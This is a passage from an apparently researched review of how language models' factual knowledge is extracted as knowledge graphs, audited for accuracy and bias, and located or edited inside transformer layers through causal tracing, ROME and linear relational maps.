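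The jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret because the newer graph has a short description of each entity, which lets the judge tell whether "Munich" means the city or the film. *GPTKB 2.0* reports that when the descriptions were hidden from the judge, the true share fell to 80.0 per cent and the false share rose to 7.7 per cent. The GPT-4.1 graph has no descriptions, so 80.0 is the fairer figure to compare with its 75.5. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from clearer triples rather than better knowledge.

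Accuracy also depends on how many triples a model produces. In a trial on 100 entities, GPT-5.1 produced a median of 47 triples per entity and the much smaller GPT-5-nano produced 8. In a hand-checked sample, 83.5 per cent of GPT-5.1's triples were true, compared with 86.5 per cent of GPT-5-nano's.

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Mining the Mind*, examined the GPT-4.1 graph in more detail. They checked 100 triples from each layer of the crawl and found that accuracy stayed about level, even though fewer and fewer of the entities were in Wikidata. They contrast the graph's 75 per cent accuracy with GPT-4.1's 90.2 per cent on MMLU, a widely used exam, and conclude that benchmarks overstate the model's accuracy. But the two figures measure different abilities, because MMLU is multiple choice and a model can recognise or guess an answer that it could not have recalled.

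Their results by subject call for similar caution. They found the most errors in politics, where 72.7 per cent of triples were true, 27.3 per cent were false and none were in between. They suggest that the model mirrors polarised political debate, but those percentages could come from a sample of only 11 triples, eight true and three false.

### What is wrong with the false ones

Ghosh and colleagues also drew triples until they had 50 that they could not verify, and looked for the fault in each:

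- In 32 of them (64 per cent), the object was wrong. The model had usually named something related. For example, it gave William McKinley, a US president who died in 1901, as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district.
- In nine (18 per cent), the subject was the problem. Some subjects were ambiguous or very obscure, and others did not exist, such as a British Army officer called John Stewart who died in 1811.
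- In nine (18 per cent), the relation made no sense. One triple links the television series *Connections* by "hasMethod" to "tt0078588", which is the series' number in the film database IMDb.

The nonsensical relations probably come from merging relation names after the crawl. If the 50 are typical, merging spoiled about 4 per cent of all triples (18 per cent of the 24.5 per cent that the web check did not confirm). In that case, GPT-4.1's answers were slightly more accurate than the graph built from them.

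The wrong objects are the most interesting for an audit because they could be false beliefs, if the model would repeat them. Duplicate entries sometimes happen to test whether it does. The GPT-4o-mini graph has five entries for the river Elbe, of which three give its length as 1,094 kilometres and two as 1,091.

The class hierarchy in that graph was less accurate than its entities. The Llama judge accepted 64 per cent of the links from a class to a more general one, while web searches confirmed that 74 per cent of the entities exist. Some of the unconfirmed entities were clearly invented, such as a series of fictional characters called "Officer K.I.T.T. XV", "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI" and so on.

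### Whom and what the model has facts about

The GPT-4.1 graph contains 1.2 million people, about a fifth of its 6.1 million entities. Ghosh and colleagues give the share as 41 per cent, which matches 1.2 million divided by the 2.9 million entities in the older GPT-4o-mini graph. Films and companies account for about 2 per cent each.

Counts like these are hard to get by asking a model about itself. When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it knew more about Chinese or Canadian entities, its answer was Chinese entities, but the graph has 3.3 times as many Canadian ones.

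Americans make up 31.5 per cent of the nationalities in the graph but 4.3 per cent of the world's population. For Indians the figures are 3.6 and 18.2 per cent, and for Chinese people about 1 and 17.6 per cent. The same skew appears in the other two graphs. The GPT-4o-mini graph records American nationality 119,000 times and Chinese nationality 3,000 times, and a similar query on the GPT-5.1 graph returns 86,000 and 1,000. Because the skew recurs in three models, it is unlikely to be an accident of one crawl. But all three crawls used English prompts and started from the same American engineer, which may partly explain the skew.

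The results for gender are less consistent. The GPT-4.1 graph has 196,000 triples that give someone's gender as female and 169,000 that give it as male, whereas Wikidata has about one woman for every five men. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenAI corrected for gender bias. But only about 22 per cent of the people in the graph have a gender triple. If the model states gender more often for women, female triples could outnumber male ones even if most people in the graph are men.

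This seems to have happened with GPT-4o-mini. It produced 15,000 female and 8,000 male gender triples, but when Hu and colleagues guessed gender from first names, 47 per cent of the names were male and 37 per cent female. The GPT-5.1 graph has 70,000 male and 34,000 female gender triples. An auditor who relied on gender triples alone would report opposite biases for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, without knowing whether the people in the two graphs differ.

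Ghosh and colleagues also searched for private information and found almost none. The graph has phone numbers for only two people and an email address for one. This suggests that the model rarely reveals private information when prompted for general facts, but the crawl did not use prompts designed to extract it.

Dates give a clearer result. Ghosh and colleagues collected 2.7 million triples with a date as their object and found that the number of dates falls steeply around June 2024, which OpenAI gives as the end of GPT-4.1's training data. Only 232 triples record a death in 2024, and few of those deaths fall in June or later. In the GPT-4o-mini graph, the drop comes after 2023, which also matches that model's cutoff. An auditor could use this method to estimate the cutoff of a model whose developer has not published it. The estimate would be rough because people keep writing about a year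 long after it ends, and the number of dates in the GPT-4.1 graph peaks at 2020, years before the cutoff.

Among the dates, the years 1753 and 1758 appear unexpectedly often, in 2,934 and 4,233 triples. Most of these triples give the year in which someone first described a plant or animal species. In those years Carl Linnaeus published the two books that founded the modern naming of plants and animals.

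### Marriages recorded in one direction

Some relations must hold in both directions. If (Miles Davis, spouse, Cicely Tyson) is true, so is (Cicely Tyson, spouse, Miles Davis). Yet the GPT-4.1 graph contains the reverse of only 16 per cent of its spouse triples and 23 per cent of its sibling triples. The GPT-4o-mini graph contains the reverse of only 2.5 per cent of its spouse triples (8,000 of 318,000).

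One possible cause is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues named in 2023. As Gao and colleagues summarise it, a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically answer "B is A". Training on "Miles Davis was born in Alton" makes "Alton" more probable after "Miles Davis was born in", but it does not directly make "Miles Davis" more probable after a question about who came from Alton. Unlike a person, a model may need to see a fact written in both orders to use it in both directions.

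This is likely to happen with marriages, because many spouses of famous people are obscure and most writing about them appears in texts about the famous partner.

A missing reverse triple is weak evidence of the reversal curse, though, because there are several other ways for it to go missing:

- The crawl may never have asked about the spouse, for instance because it stopped at the tenth layer.
- The model may have listed other facts about the spouse and left out the marriage.
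- The reverse triple may exist under another name. Ghosh and colleagues found 124,000 entities that the graph itself gives as aliases of others, about 2 per cent of the total.
- The original triple may be false, in which case its reverse should be missing.

Ghosh and colleagues ran a test that rules out some of these. They took 100 spouse triples without a reverse and asked GPT-4.1 directly for the missing reverse. It gave the right name in 9 cases, returned nothing in 13 and named someone else in 78. More than half of the 9 were already in the graph under another name. If the crawl had merely skipped facts that the model could easily produce, direct questions should have recovered many more of them.

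The result fits the reversal curse but does not prove it. Ghosh and colleagues do not report how many of the 100 original marriages were real. A better test would start with confirmed marriages, ask about both partners by their full names, and compare the two directions. Ghosh and colleagues also conclude that the model cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric. That goes too far, because they asked the model to recall a name, not to say whether marriage works both ways.

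Adding all the missing reverse triples automatically would be easy and would make the graph more complete, but it would also make the graph less faithful, since it would then contain facts that the model may be unable to produce when asked.

Some of the graph's apparent symmetry is also false. Relations such as "author" and "founder" appear in both directions for some pairs, although they can hold in only one. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to wrongly merged relation names.

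### Running the same crawl again

Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. It gave about 21 triples in 52 of the runs and about 38 in another 32. Pairs of runs within the first group had an average overlap of 0.67. In a crawl, differences like these multiply from one layer to the next.

Repeating a crawl of 100 million triples would cost too much, so *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* uses small crawls, called miniGPTKBs, that each stay within one topic: ancient Babylon, the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, or the DAX 40, an index of large German companies. GPT-4.1-mini ran each crawl ten times from the same seed and with the same prompt. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, was zero. The runs still differed, although in principle they should have been identical.

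The study measures overlap as the number of items that two runs share, divided by the number of different items in both together. For example, the first two Babylon runs produced 32 and 33 triples about King Hammurabi, seven of them identical:

overlap = 7 / (32 + 33 − 7) = 7 / 58 ≈ 0.12

The overlap was higher for entities, at 0.33 to 0.51. If two runs are the same size and their overlap is J, the share of each that appears in the other is 2J / (1 + J), so an overlap of 0.33 means that about half of each run's entities, rather than a third, appear in the other. The table adds this share to the study's own figures. Its last column also counts near-identical names, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk", as matches.

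| Topic | Average entities per run | Overlap | Share found in another run, exact names | Share found in another run, similar names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Babylon | 1,670 | 0.33 | about 50% | 58% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 163 | 0.41 | about 58% | 61% |
| DAX 40 | 274 | 0.51 | about 68% | 69% |

The number of entities was fairly stable, typically varying by 12 to 18 per cent between runs. The study concludes that the model's knowledge is consistent but worded differently each time. However, the last two columns suggest that wording explains only a small part of the disagreement. Of 1,060 entities that appeared in the first Babylon run but not the second, 152 had a close match under another name. The test for similar names was strict, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

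A closer look at 20 of the missing entities explains the disagreement better. Five were in the second run under a different spelling or description. For ten, the entity that had led to them was also missing, and for three, the model had left out the fact that linked them to it. For the last two, the model had not recognised the phrase as a name. Most of the disagreement thus came from breaks in the chain of questions, which do not show whether the model could have answered the next question. Well-known entities were more stable. In the Babylon crawls, the overlap was 0.51 for the quarter of entities with the most statements in Wikidata and 0.22 for entities that Wikidata lacks.

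Changing the seed had almost no effect. Ten Babylon crawls, each from a different starting point, including a goddess and a type of boundary stone, had the same average overlap of 0.33. Raising the temperature to 1 also made little difference.

The language of the prompt mattered far more. The number of entities ranged from 412 in Turkish to 11,759 in Italian, and even with a multilingual measure of similarity, only 22 per cent of entities had a match in another language. The English crawls took about three hours, but the Italian, German and French ones had not finished after 96. The model kept producing variants of the same thing, such as the government of Elam and then the government of Elam during the Babylonian period.

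Some other models also failed to finish. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 completed the Babylon crawl in about an hour, with 960 and 737 entities. But after 96 hours, Llama 4 Scout had reached 440,000 entities and DeepSeek-R1 190,000, and both were still running. Many of their entries were invented or off topic, including Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947. A third model, Teuken 7B, got stuck repeating a syllable, and each repetition added a new Babylonian king to its graph.

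### What combining runs repairs

The ten Babylon runs produced 53,320 different triples in total, although an average run produced only 11,671. Only 1,160 triples appeared in all ten runs. A simple remedy is to keep the triples that appear in at least three runs, which leaves 12,738.

The rule removes most one-off inventions and keeps most facts that a single run omits by accident. Suppose the model gives one fact in half of its runs and another in one run out of 20. If the runs are independent, the first fact has a 95 per cent chance of appearing in at least three of ten runs, and the second has about a 1 per cent chance.

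In practice, a run can miss all the facts about an entity at once. Two of the ten Babylon runs had the same seven triples about the Celestial Bull, and the other eight had none. The rule deletes all seven, even though the model gave identical answers both times the crawl reached the subject. To find out what a model can produce, an auditor should keep the triples from all runs and record how often each one appears.

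Combining runs also can't remove an error that the model makes every time, which suits an audit because it needs to find such errors. It doesn't correct for anything that all the runs share, such as the prompt or its language. The miniGPTKB study did not check whether its triples were true, so it can't show that the combined graphs are more accurate.

### Graphs from different stages of training

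Variation between runs also matters when comparing graphs to see what a model learned and when. Swamy, Romanou and Jaggi (2021), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Knowledge Graph Extraction*, made this comparison with RoBERTa. They trained a version from scratch and, after one, three, five and seven passes through the training text, had it fill in blanks in a fixed set of sentences. A grammar program then turned the completed sentences into triples.

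They then compared each graph with one from the published, fully trained RoBERTa, using edit distance, the smallest number of nodes and edges to add, remove or replace to turn one graph into the other. On sentences about birthplaces, the approximate distance was 141 after one pass, then fell to 135, 131 and 122 as training continued. The model was becoming more like the finished one, though this doesn't show that its triples were becoming more accurate.

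Much of the early change was also grammatical. On general-knowledge sentences, 23 of 40 new objects after the first pass were function words such as "in" and "the", compared with 9 of 40 after the third. The distances between graphs are also uncertain. In the main comparison, BERT's graph is 16.5 from RoBERTa's, while the graph from DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, is 28.5 from it. A separate calculation in the same paper gives 287 and 272, which makes DistilBERT's graph the closer one.

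Fixed sentences at least keep the questions the same at every stage. Two crawls of an unchanged model can differ in half of their entities, so an auditor who uses crawls would first have to crawl one stage several times to measure this variation. Only a larger difference between stages would be evidence of learning.

### An encyclopedia from memory

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) applied the crawling method to ordinary prose. Models wrote encyclopedia articles without access to documents, and each link in an article could become the subject of another article. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 120,000 each.

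To check an article, a smaller model split it into up to ten separate claims and compared them with evidence a program had found using only the subject's name. It marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. In a random sample of 1,000 GPT-5-mini articles, Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects. For those, the evidence supported 68.4 per cent of claims, refuted 1.2 per cent and was insufficient for 30.5 per cent.

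The share of claims without enough evidence grew with distance from the seed, from 4 per cent after one link to 43 per cent after six, while the refuted share never exceeded 2 per cent. Saeed and Razniewski argue that the model does not make more false claims about obscure subjects, and that there is just less evidence about them. This is possible, but sources are also unlikely to contradict a false claim about an obscure subject. Based on these figures, the share of claims that are true could be anywhere between 68 and 99 per cent.

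*LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a guide to the project's website, gives an example in which the number of supported claims depends heavily on the source used to check them. The example is an article about a yearly conference on computational linguistics. Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims and left six undecided. Evidence from other selected websites supported five of those six.

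The articles from the three models covered very different subjects. Among the first 120,000 articles from each model, only 20,417 subjects, about 17 per cent, appeared in all three collections. Saeed and Razniewski attribute this to real differences in knowledge, but the miniGPTKB results suggest that variation between runs may explain part of it. When GPT-4.1-mini crawled Babylon three times, only about 38 per cent of each run's entities appeared in all three runs. Some of the difference between models is probably real, but measuring it would require repeated crawls of each model.

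### Crawls and the bias of fixed benchmarks

The results partly support the claim that a crawl avoids the availability bias of fixed benchmarks. Few testers would have written questions about species named in 1758. More than half of the entities in the GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 graphs are not in Wikidata, so a benchmark made from Wikidata would have missed them.

The results of a crawl still depend on choices that people make. The seed seems to matter little, at least within one topic, but the language matters a great deal. The miniGPTKB study did not vary the wording of the prompt, but Saeed and Razniewski varied one part of it by telling the models to write from a left-leaning, neutral or conservative point of view. In articles on Dutch colonisation, the left-leaning version used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per thousand words than the conservative one. Accuracy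 hardly changed. An auditor who saw only one version could mistake a slant introduced by the prompt for the model's own.

Whoever runs a crawl also chooses how deep it goes. The Babylon crawls finished only after about 20 layers, twice the depth at which Hu and colleagues stopped their crawls of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1. The form of the question matters too. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that models can recall some facts only if they reason before answering.

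Checking the answers also reintroduces the bias of fixed benchmarks. A crawl can reach subjects that no reference work covers, but what the model writes about them is hard to score. The 68.4 per cent figure for GPT-5-mini excludes the 433 sampled subjects that Wikipedia does not cover. For 122 of those, the search of other selected websites also found no usable evidence.

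## How a transformer stores and recalls a fact

A good language model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Researchers have worked out many of the steps that produce this answer by reading the model's hidden states during a run, or by changing them to see how the answer changes. Early accounts placed most facts in the feed-forward layers, but later experiments complicate this view.

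### Feed-forward layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treat the two matrices of the feed-forward step as a list of memories. Each memory has a key k, which is a vector from the first matrix, and a value v, which is a vector from the second. For a hidden state x, and leaving out a constant term, the step computes a sum over all memories:

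FF(x) = Σ max(0, x · k) v

The product x · k measures how well the hidden state matches the key, and negative matches count as zero. Here is a small example with x = (2, 1) and three memories:

| Key | Match with x | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | (2, 0) | (6, 0) |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (5, 1). The layer adds this to the hidden state, which becomes (7, 2).

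Geva and colleagues examined what real keys match in a 16-layer model with 4,096 memories per layer. They picked 160 keys at random and collected the 25 pieces of training text that best matched each one. Human experts found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the patterns mostly concerned wording, such as text ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often concerned a topic, such as television shows.

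Multiplying a value by the matrix that the model uses to score its next token also gives a ranking of words. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word was the one that followed the text that best matched the key for up to 3.5 per cent of memories. The rate expected by chance is 0.0004 per cent, so some memories link a pattern to its continuation, but most values cannot be interpreted this simply.

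A single memory in this sense holds much less than a fact. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the memories in each layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single memory. "Seattle" would therefore usually come from a sum of hundreds of memories, so writing down one triple per neuron would not turn a feed-forward layer into a knowledge graph. The individual memories are still fairly readable. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them with the features that sparse autoencoders find and concludes that they are almost as easy to interpret.

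### From subject to answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed facts through GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. Applied to the Space Needle, their account has three steps:

1. "Needle" ends in the token "le". As the hidden state of this token passes through the early and middle layers, feed-forward steps add many attributes of the tower to it.
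2. Attention carries information from the relation's words, "is in the city of", to the final token.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the final token picks out the attribute that fits the relation and brings it over from "le".

For the first step, the team turned the hidden state of the subject's last token into a ranking of words and took the top 50. They then measured what share of these words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, ignoring common words. This share rose through the layers to almost half. At layer 22 of GPT-J, the top words for Joe Montana included "NFL" and "quarterback". When the team cancelled the early feed-forward updates in GPT-2, the share fell by about 88 per cent. Cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

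To find the order of the other two steps, they stopped the final token from attending to chosen words over several layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other words cut it by 35 to 45 per cent. That effect peaked at earlier layers, so the relation reaches the final token before the attribute does.

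Finally, they examined what attention adds to the final token. For 68 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, the answer was the top word of the attention update in at least one layer. Feed-forward updates did this for 31 per cent. In the subject's own hidden state the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention must be selecting the attribute and not just copying the most prominent one. In 30 per cent of these cases in GPT-2, and 39 per cent in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head already linked the subject to the answer, so attention layers seem to store some facts themselves.

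The evidence is weakest for the early layers, where turning a hidden state into words gives only a rough idea of its content. How much each component contributes also differs between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward layers at the subject's last token.

Some of the information can also bypass the subject. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined facts that depend on a date, such as who led a country in a given year. In four open models, information about the year reached the answer by two routes. One route changed the subject's hidden state to reflect the year, and the other went straight to the final token. The models used both routes for most prompts, and the effects added up. *Tracing Relational Knowledge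 Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the three steps as the standard account, but cites later findings that several mechanisms contribute to the same answer.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had earlier asked which hidden states matter most for a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

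1. In the clean run, the model gets the normal prompt and answers "Seattle". The experimenter saves all the hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter replaces one hidden state with its saved clean version and lets the model continue.

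Replacing a hidden state with one from another run is called activation patching. The effect of the restored state is the probability that it recovers:

effect = P(answer with noise and one clean state) − P(answer with noise)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-J, given a prompt about the Space Needle, assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise. If restoring a state raised it to 0.462, that would recover half of the lost probability.

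Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the hidden state of the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. Restoring the outputs of feed-forward layers at this token instead recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When they held the feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values, restoring a hidden state in one of the lowest layers had no effect. This suggests that the restored state works through the feed-forward steps that follow.

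Meng and colleagues concluded from this that middle feed-forward layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them at the subject's last token. But tracing measures the information in a hidden state, which includes contributions from every earlier layer. They had to change the weights to test whether the middle feed-forward layers store the facts.

### Rewriting one fact

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, here called W. A key now means the activations of all the layer's neurons together, not the vector of a single neuron, and W turns each key into a value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method does the following:

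1. It records the layer's key at the subject's last token, averaged over several short random texts placed before the name. This gives k*.
2. It searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
3. It changes W so that k* produces v*:

new W = W + (v* − Wk*) uᵀ / (u · k*), where u = C⁻¹k*

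Multiplying the new W by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which equals the required v*. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text, and including it minimises the edit's effect on other keys. The change is called "rank-one" because it is a single column vector times a single row vector.

Meng and colleagues tested this on false statements that the model initially rated as unlikely. After the edit, GPT-2 XL rated the new answer as more likely than the correct one in nearly all of 7,500 cases, and for 96 per cent of reworded prompts. For prompts about similar subjects, it still rated the correct answer as more likely 75 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent before the edit and 40 per cent after ordinary further training on the new fact. The edits also affected text that did not repeat the new statement. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's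 field to medicine, the model wrote that he collaborated with "a fellow physician".

Edits worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where tracing had also found the largest effects. This match seemed to confirm that the team had found where the model stores its facts. But one result already fit poorly with a simple graph. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" did not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so each direction needed its own edit.

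### Why tracing does not show where to edit

Hase and colleagues compared tracing effects with editing success one fact at a time, which is a stricter test than comparing averages over many facts, as Meng and colleagues had done. For 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, they measured the tracing effect in the feed-forward layers and how well an edit at the same place worked. If tracing locates a stored fact, an edit should work better where that fact has a large tracing effect.

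Hase and colleagues found that edits did not work better at the layers where tracing had located a fact. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. Tracing had placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 worked for nearly all of them.

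ROME alone may not be a fair test of tracing, because its average score exceeded 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

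Their proposed explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, and an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. If this is right, tracing shows where the model carries information during a run, while a successful edit shows only that changing the edited layer can alter the answer. Tracing still helped identify the right token to edit, but not the right layer.

Newer evidence supports separating the two questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing results had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with two other ways of locating facts, so tracing probably measures something real. Tracing matched the best layers for editing almost perfectly in LLaDA (0.98) but only weakly in Dream (0.33). Even the strong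 match concerns layers in general and doesn't show that tracing could locate an individual fact.

### An edge without an address

The tracing and editing experiments give little support for the idea that an association in a model's weights can be found and deleted like a line in a graph file. If someone deletes the line (Space Needle, lies in the city, Seattle) from a graph file, no query will return it.

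The layer where a fact seems to be stored can change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such experiments, traced "Seattle" to layer 18 with the prompt "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and to layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three prompts linking the Eiffel Tower to Paris led to layers 12, 16 and 20. These are only a few examples, but a fact stored in one place should trace to the same layer however the prompt is worded.

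A model may also have several routes to the same fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, used activation patching to look for small sets of steps that suffice to compute an attribute. Each set needed several steps and often skipped layers, and different sets could produce the same fact. They suggest that this spread may explain why tracing and editing give conflicting results. They do not know whether the model uses the extra routes in an ordinary run, or whether these are leftovers from training that work only under experimental intervention.

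A triple can therefore describe what a model has learned without corresponding to any one part of the model. If a developer edits layer 6 to remove a dangerous fact and shows that the model no longer produces it, an auditor can't conclude that the fact was in layer 6, or that it is gone. The auditor needs to test other wordings, the reverse direction of the fact, and other routes through the model separately.

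### How a question reaches the stored content

*From Parameters to Answers* studies how a question leads to a stored fact by separating two kinds of information in a hidden state, content and routing. Content is information that supports the answer, such as the fact that Kenya is in Africa. Routing specifies which fact the question asks for.

The main experiment used Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 36 layers. The researchers asked it which continent Kenya is in and, separately, which continent China is in, then took the difference between the hidden states at the end of the two questions. They removed parts of this difference, including the part that distinguishes continents, and used the remainder as their estimate of the routing. They repeated this for 24 new pairs of countries with two test wordings, which gave 96 questions.

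At every layer, the estimate correctly showed which of the two countries the question was about, but layers 28 to 36 were the only ones where deleting or reversing it hurt the answer more than random changes of the same size. Over a similar range of layers, the hidden state came to favour the correct continent, doing so for 70 per cent of questions at layer 21, 97 per cent at layer 28 and all of them at layer 33.

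Reversing the routing signal at layer 32 pushed the later content towards the other country's continent, but this raised the wrong answer above the right one in only 15 of the 96 cases. Deleting the signal changed no answers and had no confirmed effect on later content. The signal can therefore steer retrieval, but the experiment doesn't show that retrieval depends on it.

These results are still consistent with the idea that information about the question guides the retrieval of an attribute, but the steps overlap instead of following a neat order, and their timing varies between models. In a related task with two countries in each prompt, Gemma showed a partly similar pattern, while Llama had no sustained range of layers in which routing mattered. Graphs decoded from hidden states need careful interpretation, because a signal can be readable many layers before changing it measurably affects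 the answer.

The content was more general than a preference for one word. In all three models, a change computed from answers such as "Africa" and "Asia" also shifted answers from "African" towards "Asian". However, the change rarely worked when the model had to answer in made-up code words, so the content depended at least partly on the form of the answer.

### Facts in the geometry of embeddings

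Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, question whether feed-forward layers need to store facts. They propose that the facts are stored in the embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before the first layer. Miles Davis's embedding could combine a code for "trumpet" with a code for "Alton". The feed-forward layer would then use the relation in the prompt to select one of them, and the same selection mechanism would work for any musician.

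They proved that this can work in a one-layer transformer. For N subjects and R relations, an embedding length proportional to R log N is enough, so doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed amount to the length. Total storage still grows with the number of subjects, because each has its own embedding. The model has about as many parameters in total as one with a large key-value memory, but far fewer of them are in the feed-forward layer.

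The team then trained small transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether ordinary training produces this solution. With 16 relations, embeddings of length 128 were enough for the model to learn every fact. When they froze the embeddings at random values, so that the other weights had to store the facts, the model needed embeddings of length 512.

A transfer test gives the most direct evidence. After training, the team froze the feed-forward layer, invented a new set of random facts and calculated subject embeddings that encoded them. The model reached substantial accuracy on the new facts without retraining, whereas a layer that had stored the old facts should have failed completely.

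The model's mistakes also fit this account. When its embeddings were too short, at length 48, it answered 59 per cent of questions correctly. In 84 per cent of its errors, it gave a true attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation, such as "Alton" when asked for Davis's instrument. Random guessing would produce such an answer 0.37 per cent of the time. Larger models may have a similar weakness. *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions* (2025) found that they often hold the relevant knowledge but fail to select the right piece of it.

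In the geometric account, as in the 2023 study by Geva and colleagues, the subject vector holds many attributes and the model uses the relation to select from them. The difference is that the feed-forward layer selects facts instead of storing them. The geometric account also makes it even less plausible that a fact has an address, since all the edges that leave Miles Davis share one vector, and the relation determines only how the model reads it.

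Real models probably store facts in both their embeddings and their layers. A name like "Space Needle" spans several tokens, so no single embedding can hold its attributes, and the model has to assemble them as it runs. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the assembled attributes in five language models by fitting linear maps from the subject's hidden state to the answer, an approach related to linear relational embeddings. They then tested three of the models on facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata that each model could already complete fairly well. At the best layer, about three quarters of the way through the model, the maps ranked the correct answer first in 53 to 55 per cent of cases, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always choosing the most common answer.

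The maps worked less well on the embeddings than on the middle layers, which fits the gradual enrichment that Geva and colleagues described. Ravfogel and colleagues intervened only in their small transformers, so for the larger models they showed that a linear map can recover many attributes from the subject's hidden state, but not that the models select attributes this way.

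## Reading a relation out of hidden states with a linear map

Hernandez and colleagues used a linear relational embedding (LRE), which consists of a matrix and an offset for each relation, to map a subject's hidden state to the object's. They calculated both from the model, without training anything. Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton had proposed such maps around 2000.

### Deriving the map

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the hidden state of the subject's last token after a middle layer, and o the hidden state of the prompt's last token after the final layer, which the model turns into "trumpet". With the rest of the prompt fixed, everything the model does between the two is a function F, so o = F(s). This function runs through many layers and is far from linear. Close to any particular state s₀, however, a first-order approximation works:

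F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. Multiplying out gives a matrix and an offset:

F(s) ≈ Js + b, where b = F(s₀) − Js₀

For a single subject, this is ordinary calculus. The hypothesis is that J and b hardly depend on the musician, so one pair works for the whole relation. Hernandez and colleagues calculate J and b for eight subjects and average them to get W and b. Each of the eight prompts also includes the other seven facts as examples, which makes the model likely to answer with an instrument.

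The averaged matrix gets the direction of a change roughly right but makes the change too small. For four relations that they checked, moving from one subject to another changed the model's output 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as W predicted. One reason may be layer normalisation, a step that rescales hidden states, so that differences in their size don't carry through. The remedy is to multiply W by a constant β:

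LRE(s) = βWs + b

They used a single β for each model. For GPT-J it was 2.25.

### Faithfulness and causality

One of two tests of a map's quality is faithfulness, which here means only the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same top token.

A map could be faithful by picking up information that the model never uses. The causality test therefore uses the map to change the model's answer. To turn Miles Davis into a guitarist, take the output state o′ that the model computes for the guitarist Cat Stevens, and work backwards to the change in s that should produce it:

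Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

The experimenter adds Δs to the hidden state for Miles Davis and lets the model continue. The edit succeeds if the top token is now "guitar". In practice, the inverse keeps only the strongest directions of W, because inverting the weak ones mostly amplifies noise.

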